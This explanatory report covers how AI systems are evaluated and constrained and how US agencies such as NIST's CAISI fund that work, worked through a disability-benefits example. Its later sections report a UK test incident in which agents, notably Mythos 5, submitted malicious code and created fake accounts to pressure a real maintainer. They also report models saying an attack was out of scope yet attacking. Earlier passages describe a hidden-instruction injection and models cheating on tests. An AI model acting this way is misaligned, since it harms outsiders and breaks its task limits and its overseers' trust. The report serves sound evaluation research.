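# Missing tools for measuring and constraining AI systems, and US federal research funding for them

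## The tools, the agencies that fund them and the budget terms

Tools for measuring and constraining AI systems are the tests, software and procedures people use to find out what a system does and keep it within limits. Measurement covers what a system can do, how it behaves in use and why it behaved as it did. Constraint covers what a system may take in, produce or act on. AI developers build many of these tools for their own products. Governments need them too, because a public body that cannot test a system must rely on the seller's claims. In the United States, several federal agencies fund or conduct research on these tools, mostly with money that Congress appropriates one year at a time.

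### The tools, in one example

Suppose a public agency uses an AI agent to process disability benefit claims. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal. This one reads the application form and medical letters, looks up the claimant's earnings in a government database, requests missing documents, and then approves the claim, refuses it or passes it to a caseworker.

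Before signing a contract, the agency needs to evaluate whether the agent can do the work. An evaluation is a structured procedure that produces evidence about what an AI system can or will do. The agency might run the agent on 2,000 claims that experienced caseworkers have already decided and compare the decisions. The supplier may instead quote a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The score shows how the agent ranks against its rivals on those tasks, but perhaps very little about how well it handles disability claims. Even if the score is relevant, an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time makes 20,000 wrong decisions a year in an office that handles 400,000 claims a year, and the percentage does not show whether the mistakes are spread evenly or affect mainly one group, such as self-employed people with untidy records.

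The agency may also care less about how well the agent performs alone than about how well its caseworkers perform with the agent's help. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. If caseworkers decide 93 per cent of claims correctly by themselves and 94 per cent with the agent's help, the uplift is one percentage point, however well the agent scores alone. Researchers also measure uplift on harmful tasks, for instance to estimate how much a model would help a novice trying to make a pathogen.

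An agent's performance on old claims is a poor guide to how it will handle hostile ones. For example, a fraudster could hide an instruction to approve the claim in a scanned letter, using white text that the agent can read but a caseworker can't see. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave, using this trick and many others. A successful attack proves that a failure can happen and shows how, but unlike an error rate, it doesn't show how often. A red team that finds nothing may only have run out of time or ideas.

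The agency will want to prevent some failures outright. A guardrail is a mechanism that blocks, filters or limits a system's inputs, outputs or actions. One guardrail might let the agent read the earnings database but not alter it, and another might hold every refusal until a caseworker signs it. Guardrails also have drawbacks, such as making honest claimants wait when a filter stops too many harmless letters.

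Once the agent is at work, the benefit rules change, applicants learn which wording succeeds, and the supplier updates the underlying model. Monitoring is collecting and analysing evidence about a system after its release. The office could have caseworkers decide a random sample of claims afresh every week and check whether their decisions increasingly differ from the agent's. Counting successful appeals would be cheaper, but it would miss everyone who gave up after a wrong refusal.

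If a claimant loses her benefit and asks why, the agent can write a fluent explanation, but that explanation is itself an output and may not match the process that led to the decision. Interpretability is a set of methods for explaining a model's behaviour, often by studying its internal workings.

Much of the evidence so far may have come from the supplier, who wants the sale. In independent checking, someone with no stake in the result runs the tests, or at least reviews them, and has enough access to repeat the work. Finally, the office needs assurance on file, which is the documented argument and evidence that a system is fit for a stated use. Assurance that the agent is fit to sort claims into queues does not establish that it is fit to refuse them.

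### Four grades of underdevelopment

A tool can fall short for quite different reasons, and money that cures one kind of shortfall can be useless against another.

| Grade | State of the tool | What it would look like in the benefits office | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody has built it | The office wants early warning that the agent has begun to misread a new medical form, and no method exists | Basic research |
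| Unproven | It exists, without good evidence that it works | A supplier sells a bias checker but has never compared its verdicts with cases where the answer is known | Validation studies |
| Laboratory-only | It works under research conditions, with no good evidence from real use | A detector catches hidden instructions in researchers' clean test letters; nobody knows how it does on faxes and handwriting | Field trials and engineering |
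| Out of reach | It works, but those who need it cannot obtain or use it | The best test requires the model's internals, which the supplier keeps secret, or specialists the office cannot afford | Access rights, cheaper versions, trained staff |

Each grade applies to a tool for a particular use and user. There may be good evidence that a test works for a chatbot that answers questions, but none that it works for an agent that alters records. A developer may use an interpretability method on its model every day, while the public agency that bought the model has no way to use that method.

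Tools also don't move through the grades in order. Plenty of software reaches the market while still unproven, and a subsidy that put an unproven checker into every benefits office would create false confidence. Research grants do little for a tool that is out of reach because a contract forbids outsiders from inspecting the model.

### The agencies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, describes itself as the nation's lead agency for measurement science and standards (NIST, 2026). In AI, it does research and testing and develops guidelines and voluntary standards. CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates advanced AI models, is part of NIST.

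Congress set up the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950 to promote the progress of science. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, it is a major source of federal support for university research, especially in the social sciences, mathematics and computer science. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the Defense Department's agency for risky, ambitious research. It runs time-limited programmes and pays companies and universities to do most of the work. The Energy Department runs a network of national laboratories that have some of the world's largest supercomputers and long experience with nuclear weapons and other classified science.

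Most federally funded research serves the mission of the agency that pays for it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025) points out. This affects which tools get built. DARPA has a reason to pay for tests of military systems, and the Energy Department for tests of what a model knows about nuclear science. An office that pays disability benefits has needs that fit neither mission well.

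### CAISI's names and mandate

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been presented as national security measures and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he thought the unresolved question was whether lawmakers would give it enough resources and authority.

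In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Below, CAISI refers to the centre under any of its three names. Federal pages also mix the names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* has the new name at the top and, further down, a news item about a "CAISI" assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026.

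The official mandate makes CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems and for joint research on them. It gives the centre six duties:

- develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
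- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off);
- work out evaluation methods and run evaluations with other parts of the government, among them the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies;
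- represent American interests abroad, against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome and in favour of American dominance of international standards.

The 2025 and 2026 versions of this list are almost identical. The later one replaces "AI" with "SI" and refers to NIST staff instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, so the second renaming did not change the centre's job. That job covers a wide range of evaluation but little other work. The list does not mention monitoring systems in use, interpretability or grants to outside researchers, and the risks it singles out are very different from a wrongly refused disability claim. The agreements are voluntary, so the mandate gives CAISI no power to make a developer hand over a model.

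The centre's place in the government may be less settled than its duties. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

### "Super intelligence" in federal documents

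The centre's latest name follows from Executive Order 14434, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other texts that are not statutes. The new terms cover the same technology. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The agent in the benefits office fits that definition, as does much simpler software.

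The new label can cause confusion because, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'*, it was already a term of art. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system, real or imagined, that far exceeds human ability in all areas. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts find the government's usage more aspirational than accurate. A federal programme with "SI" in its title may therefore concern ordinary AI.

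Statutes still refer to AI, and agencies need not rewrite existing regulations, contracts and grants. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to those statutes. Agencies moved faster, and by 30 September NIST had retitled a topic page from 2017 *Super intelligence*. The State Department extended the wording to emails, speeches and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). Wiley expects the new term to appear in calls for research proposals and procurement papers as well. Anyone tracing federal money across the change has to search for both terms.

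### From request to award

Federal research money passes through several stages, and announcements include dollar figures for nearly all of them. The first is the budget request, in which the President asks Congress for certain sums, but agencies receive no money from the request itself.

An authorisation is a law that sets up a programme or permits its funding. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that an authorisation defines what the government may do but, even if it names an amount, does not by itself provide authority to spend. That authority comes from an appropriation, which Congress normally enacts for a fiscal year running from October to September. House rules have required an authorisation before an appropriation since 1837, and Senate rules since 1850, but Congress can waive these rules and fund a programme that has no current authorisation.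 An authorised programme can also receive no money. When the regular appropriations bills are late, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* describes as temporary funding in their absence.

An executive order does not provide money either. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 called for a classified process to benchmark the cyber capabilities of advanced models, a voluntary review of those models before release, and a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order relied on existing appropriations and did not make clear how agencies would pay for the new work. The Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested 2027 funds for it.

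An agency's appropriation can include earmarks, which are funds that Congress directs to named outside projects. The agency cannot spend these funds on its own research, so the appropriation can make its research funding look larger than it is. Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service, counted more than $1.7 billion of earmarks in the 2026 bill that funds NIST, NSF and several other agencies. Some of those earmarks are in the account that pays for NIST's research.

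NIST's total budget can be a misleading guide to its research funding. The total rose 60 per cent, from $1,157.0 million in fiscal year 2025 to $1,847.1 million in 2026, according to a NIST budget briefing (2026). Without earmarks, the 2026 total is $1,183.9 million, a rise of 2.3 per cent. Funding for NIST's own research programme fell by $13.25 million, according to an earlier NIST briefing (2026). For 2027, the President requested a total of $854.0 million, and the House draft that NIST listed in June came to $1,299.8 million. The extra money in the House draft was for earmarks and a programme that assists manufacturers. For NIST's own research, the draft included $725.4 million, slightly less than the $729.2 million requested.

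An appropriation permits an agency to commit money, and research begins when the agency commits it. The agency may pay its own scientists, as NIST largely does, or make an award, which is a grant or contract that commits money to a specific team for specific work. NSF spends most of its research money through awards. An award's announced total often covers several years, so a grant of $5 million over five years provides about $1 million a year. Awards are funded from appropriations, so adding the two together counts the same dollars twice.

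## Measuring what a model can do

A capability evaluation estimates how well a model can perform some kind of task under conditions the tester sets. Most of these evaluations are automated benchmarks, in which software runs the tasks and scores the answers, often using a second model to do the scoring. In January 2026 CAISI issued a draft guide to these benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, for technical staff who build, use or test language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary, with three parts on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepts that benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but thinks they may suit organisations that are short of time, expertise or money.

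### Choosing what to measure

AI 800-2 starts with the objective of the evaluation, and the later steps depend on it. "Can this agent handle disability claims?" is too vague to test. A benefits office could instead ask how often the agent reaches the decision that two experienced caseworkers agreed on, using complete applications from the past year. That question specifies the tasks, the comparison and the score. It leaves out incomplete applications, so a good result wouldn't show whether the agent can handle them.

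Many benchmarks are named after a broad ability but test something narrower. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman put it near the top of CAISI's list of open measurement questions. Their example is a claim about mathematical reasoning based on accuracy at maths problems. A model can get such problems right by reasoning or by recalling similar ones, and the score is the same either way.

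*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) examined how common such problems are. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something with a vague or contested definition, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16 per cent of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. The paper recommends that designers define the concept they want to measure, keep unrelated skills out of the test and justify the link between the test and the concept. The sample consists of published academic work, so the percentages may not hold for the private tests that developers and governments use, though buyers mostly see scores on published tests.

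### Choosing the tasks

The tasks should represent the work the tester cares about. The benefits office can draw a random sample of old claims, but published benchmarks are rarely random samples. GPQA-Diamond, a popular science test, consists of multiple-choice questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This filter makes the answer key more dependable, but the questions don't necessarily resemble scientists' daily work.

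Tasks also become too easy. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), five models scored between 95 and 100 per cent on each of three sets of high-school competition problems, so those sets can no longer distinguish strong models from one another.

Leaked questions can do more damage, because the resulting score looks normal. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include the questions and answers from a public benchmark. The model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data. CAISI's list also includes how to determine the overlap between training data and test questions.

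One remedy is to keep the questions secret. CAISI built a private test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. Hidden checks then determine how much of the new version works. SWE-Bench Verified is a public set of real problems from open-source projects. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that CAISI tested in April 2026, trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 5 percentage points on the public test (74 to 79) and by 16 on the private one (44 to 60).

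Leakage could produce that pattern, but so could a real weakness at the kind of work in PortBench, for which CAISI allows twice as much computation per task. To distinguish them, a tester would need new, unpublished problems of the same kind as the public ones.

Keeping a test private also has drawbacks, because other researchers cannot check it for faulty questions or repeat the measurement. The questions can also become less secret as the test is used. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own cloud servers, but it reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through online services, so it had to send the questions outside its own systems.

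### NIST's testbed with withheld data

In July, NIST (2026) launched a broader version of the same remedy, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations with suitable data can submit a dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the models on data the developers never see, then publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The data provider learns how well leading models perform on its own task without having to build a test system.

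This could suit the benefits office well because it can't publish its claimants' medical letters. NIST promises to protect submitted data as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that isn't classified.

AITE is still very small. It opened with results from a single model and three tests, on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. NIST plans to expand it in four phases and eventually wants hundreds of tasks. The phases have no dates, and their timing depends on capacity and outside interest, according to the road map. In the first phase NIST will accept only "a very limited number" of new tests and models, favouring datasets that are easy to add and likely to have an impact.

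Withholding data also does not improve construct validity. NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and suggest that some generalisation may become possible once the testbed has far more data and tasks.

### Setting the conditions

The second part of AI 800-2 covers running the evaluation. A score reflects a model together with its instructions, tools, computing budget and settings, and changing any of these can change the score. Elicitation is the search for conditions that bring out a model's full ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government testing bodies, covers elicitation experiments in its own guide to automated evaluations, along with writing and debugging the test code.

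CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 shows how much the prompt can affect a model's score. For the three mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from the developer that asked for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence score. Without this prompt, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. That drop is at least as large as the gap between the best and worst of the five models on those tests, so leaving the prompt out could have put GLM-5.2 last on all three.

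Token budgets have a similar effect. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an agent with more tokens can make more attempts at a task. CAISI allowed the equivalent of 500,000 output tokens for each SWE-Bench problem and a million for PortBench. Honest evaluators can report different scores for the same model on the same questions because they use different prompts, budgets and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps). CAISI thinks these differences are the likely reason its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than those of other evaluators.

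Guardrails also make capabilities harder to measure. If a model refuses to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw), evaluators learn little about whether it could write one. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the leading American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's cooperation.

CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's published scores for GLM-5.2 on two benchmarks to rule out configuration errors in its own set-up. It ran the model in a compressed form, apparently the one that Z.ai serves to customers.

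The right test conditions depend on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack should try hard to bring out its full ability, because a weak effort can make the model seem less capable than it is. The benefits office should test the exact configuration it will buy. Comparing models is also difficult because the same scaffolding may suit some better than others.

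### Scoring the answers

Scoring is simple when each question has one right answer, but scores can mislead when a test gives partial credit. ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model can earn up to 16 flags for progress, from reproducing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, and NIST later reported 32 per cent for Kimi K3, another Chinese model. These figures are shares of the available flags, so GLM-5.2's score doesn't mean that it fully exploited a fifth of the flaws. PortBench also gives partial credit, and a program that passes 80 per cent of the checks may still be useless to its owner.

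Testers increasingly use another model to mark open-ended answers. This is cheap and consistent, but the marking model can repeat the same mistake across many answers. Testers can check its marks by having people mark a random sample and counting how often they disagree with it. CAISI still lists the proper use and validation of marking models as an open question. The models being tested can also cheat, for instance by finding the answer in the test files, and an automated scorer may give them full marks.

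A score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, and Keller and colleagues complain that many evaluations have no human baseline. If the agent agrees with the official decision on 90 per cent of old claims, the office should find out how often a second caseworker would agree with that decision. The answer might be 98 per cent or 88 per cent, which would lead to opposite purchasing decisions.

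### Reporting uncertainty

Suppose a model answers 160 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly, a score of 80 per cent. The uncertainty in that score depends on what it is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions.

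For generalised accuracy, the 200 questions are a sample, and a different 200 would have produced a somewhat different score. The usual formula for the standard error, the typical size of this sampling error, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

A 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 5.5 percentage points, in each direction. The model's accuracy on questions of this kind plausibly lies between 74.5 and 85.5 per cent.

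If a model always gives the same answers and gets 160 of 200 benchmark questions right, a second run on the same questions will also produce exactly 160 correct answers. Its score on those 200 questions therefore has no sampling error.

Real models' answers often vary from run to run. Suppose the model always gets 140 of 200 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 40 right half the time. Its average score is still 80 per cent, but averaging repeated runs now gives a more precise estimate of that score.

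| Model's behaviour | Runs per question | 95% margin, benchmark accuracy | 95% margin, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers every time | 1 or 10 | 0 | ±5.5 points |
| Wavers on 40 questions | 1 | ±3.1 points | ±5.5 points |
| Wavers on 40 questions | 10 | ±1.0 point | ±4.7 points |

Running the benchmark ten times removes most of the uncertainty about the model's score on those questions, but little of the uncertainty about how it would score on the wider population of questions. Halving the 5.5-point margin takes about 800 questions instead of 200. This assumes that the questions are a random sample of that population, which is true of few benchmarks. The margin also leaves out errors caused by leaked questions or a faulty answer key.

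Confusing the two quantities can lead people to understate or overstate uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A supplier could then truthfully claim the higher benchmark score without good evidence that its model is better at that kind of work. Someone who cares only about the fixed questions but uses the formula above will report far too much uncertainty.

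AI 800-3 also proposes generalised linear mixed models, a technique well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. A simple version assigns each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and treats the difficulties as draws from a wider distribution. The gap between ability and difficulty determines the odds of a correct answer. Because the analysis uses the results of many AI models on the same questions, it can often estimate generalised accuracy with a narrower margin of error than the simple average. But it needs more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data. If the assumptions are wrong, the narrower margin may overstate how precise the estimate is.

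NIST tried the method on results from 22 models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. This may be because different things are hard for people and models, or because the labels were poor.

The method also separates variation between questions from variation in a model's answers to the same question, which an average score combines. The models averaged about 83 per cent on two sets of tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one on whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, they tended to succeed or fail consistently on a given question. On the logic problems, their answers to the same question varied more. The difference would matter to an office that decides benefit claims, because the second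 pattern means that two identical claims could get different decisions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the related argument that accuracy alone is not enough, drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and 12 measures of reliability.

CAISI's reports include margins, which readers need to interpret the scores. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 ± 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8 ± 5.4. The margins are standard errors, so a 95 per cent interval is about twice as wide, and the data does not show which model is better. The usual formula for the standard error is also unreliable for scores at or near 100 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 100.0 ± 0.0 on a set of 30 mathematics problems, but a model that fails one in ten such problems would still get all 30 right about 4 per cent of the time.

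### What a CAISI assessment yields

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) combines these steps. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, with abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested a lag of about two months.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Public questions? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
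|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software problems | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security puzzles | Yes | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs | No | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | No | 79% | 46% |

CAISI turns such a table into one number per model using item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as θ − δ increases. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 roughly 14 times the odds, so it should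 succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

The single number hides how much the gap between the two models varies from test to test. They tie on one mathematics test and are more than 30 points apart on three other tests. The size of the lag therefore depends on which tests are included and how much weight each gets. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, which is reasonable, but a buyer who wants help only with mathematics would see almost no lag.

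CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. This is a good reason to trust CAISI's estimate more. Leaked questions do not fully explain the disagreement, since the gap is also wide on the security puzzles, which are public, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score there from a subset. CAISI has its own institutional interest, since its mandate includes assessing adversaries' systems and promoting American standards. Outsiders can repeat the public tests, but not PortBench or the withheld ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

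CAISI used the same method to assess GLM-5.2. It placed the June 2026 model level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI can produce these assessments quickly, but they soon become outdated. It published the GLM-5.2 results on 17 July, a month after the model came out, and NIST dates the release of the successor, GLM-5.3, to 14 August. The reports are useful for tracking international competition and cyber risk, but none of the nine benchmarks in the DeepSeek evaluation resembles a disability claim.

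### Uplift studies

To measure uplift, researchers randomly assign people to do a task either with the AI system (the treatment group) or with their usual tools (the control group). They then compare the groups on an outcome they chose in advance, such as the share of correct decisions or the time per claim. Random assignment should roughly even out differences in skill or enthusiasm between the groups.

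Asking people whether an AI system helped them is a poor substitute for a controlled experiment. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues (2025) gave 16 programmers a total of 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The slowdown is no guide to current AI tools, which have improved a lot since then, but the programmers' mistaken belief shows why a study needs a control condition.

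Small effects take large samples to detect. The benefits office would need about 9,500 claims in each group, each with a trustworthy correct answer, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting its uplift from 93 to 94 per cent at the usual significance level. It would need more if some caseworkers are much better than others, because claims decided by the same person are not independent.

Studies of dangerous tasks have the opposite problem, with few participants and very rare successes. In a study where 20 novices attempt a difficult laboratory procedure with a model's help and 20 without it, two might succeed, both with the model. Even if the model made no difference, both successes would fall in that group about one time in four. Researchers also can't let novices make a pathogen, so they use harmless stand-in tasks, which again raises the problem of construct validity. CAISI's list includes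 the question of how to measure whether AI helps people with physical work such as realistic biology experiments.

Uplift researchers can borrow two reporting standards from medicine, which has long experience with randomised trials. CONSORT lists what a paper on a trial's results should contain, and SPIRIT does the same for the plan that researchers write beforehand. Federal guidance is at an earlier stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft, NIST SP 2400-801, on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027.

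### Grading the gap

CAISI already ranks general-purpose models on short tasks with checkable answers within weeks, so public money is hardly needed to invent another way of doing this. But most benchmarks have not been shown to support claims about a broad ability or performance in a particular job. Validation studies would help most here. They would measure how well systems with known benchmark scores do the actual work, and check whether the scores predicted it. NIST's August 2026 draft of TEVV-Athlon, a customisable evaluation framework, is aimed at real-world outcomes, but the studies would still need to be done (NIST, 2026).

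The statistical methods in AI 800-3 work, but many offices can't use them, only because nobody on staff knows how. Training and free software would fix this cheaply. Testing models on an agency's own withheld data is limited to the laboratory for now, because AITE has only three tests and none involves office work. More capacity would help AITE more than new theory would.

Uplift studies are a sound method for ordinary work, but a study with thousands of claims is too large for a small agency to run, so several agencies with similar work might share one. For dangerous tasks, uplift studies remain unproven because nobody can safely check whether success at a stand-in task predicts success at the real one.

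## Testing whether a result will hold in use

The benefits office has to find out what its agent can do and also predict what it will do unprompted over thousands of claims, for instance when a medical letter is missing and every permitted way of getting it has failed. A good test result can be a poor guide to that if the test differs from the work, the agent finds a shortcut to the score, the model recognises the test, or the failure is too rare to show up.

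### A test that differs from the work

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well models could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two of these networks. In each run, the agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, because they would have hidden some of the models' ability.

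In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. They came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic.

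The rate of nine runs in 43 (21 per cent) doesn't predict how often customers would see this behaviour, because they get the model with its filters on. The task was also unusually frustrating, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters. But the set-up can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, and the five other models took no such actions in their 44 runs.

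### The replay study

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the worst run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, to find out what the behaviour depended on. Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. The researchers edited that summary to make it look as if the agent had learned certain facts earlier, then let the agent continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access generated the replies from outside services, so the agent could not harm anyone.

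The researchers tested each model on nine versions of the summary, with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 clarifications added, and ran each version 25 times. One clarification was that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

| What the researchers changed | What Mythos 5 did | What the result shows |
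|---|---|---|
| Added facts showing that the target was real | Its attack rate did not fall; it attacked in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications | Better information was not enough to stop it |
| Asked questions instead of letting it work | With about four clarifications or more, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope | Its answers did not predict its actions |
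| Added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications | It attacked in 3 of 25 runs | An explicit ban stopped most attacks, but not all |

With only 25 runs, the true attack rate under the ban could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 31 per cent. The ban was in the summary, but operators would more often put such an instruction in the original prompt, where it might work better.

The mismatch between answers and actions makes any test that consists of questions less reliable. A benefits office could ask its agent whether it may open a neighbour's file, get the right answer and learn little about what the agent does forty steps into a difficult claim. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the mismatch depends on the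 question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch.

Järviniemi and colleagues also report a broader test of eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge, and the researchers counted how often the agent then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

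| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Continued the attack when replaying the July run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Frequently |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Left out of the main comparison |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Frequently |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Frequently |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Frequently |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Frequently |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Frequently |
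| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Never |

GPT-5.5 made no attacks in 500 runs but attacked frequently in the replay. Part of the difference is that the replay figures include preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. The starting point probably matters more, because the agent in the replay took over an attack that was already half finished. In the 100 challenges, the reasons for not attacking were also mostly practical obstacles in GPT-5.5's reasoning, but mostly harm or the limits of the task in Opus 5.5's. A model that doesn't attack because of practical obstacles may start to once the work gets easier or the model becomes more capable.

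Two tests of the same behaviour can give very different results, which is a useful warning to the tester. In AISI's test, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in one of 300 runs. In Anthropic's own simulations, it took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A buyer who saw only one of these figures would have had no reason to doubt it.

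Testers can also compare their test cases with a sample of real work before running the test. The benefits office might find that its 2,000 old claims are all complete files, while a third of the claims the agent receives in use have already been half processed by somebody else.

### Shortcuts to the score

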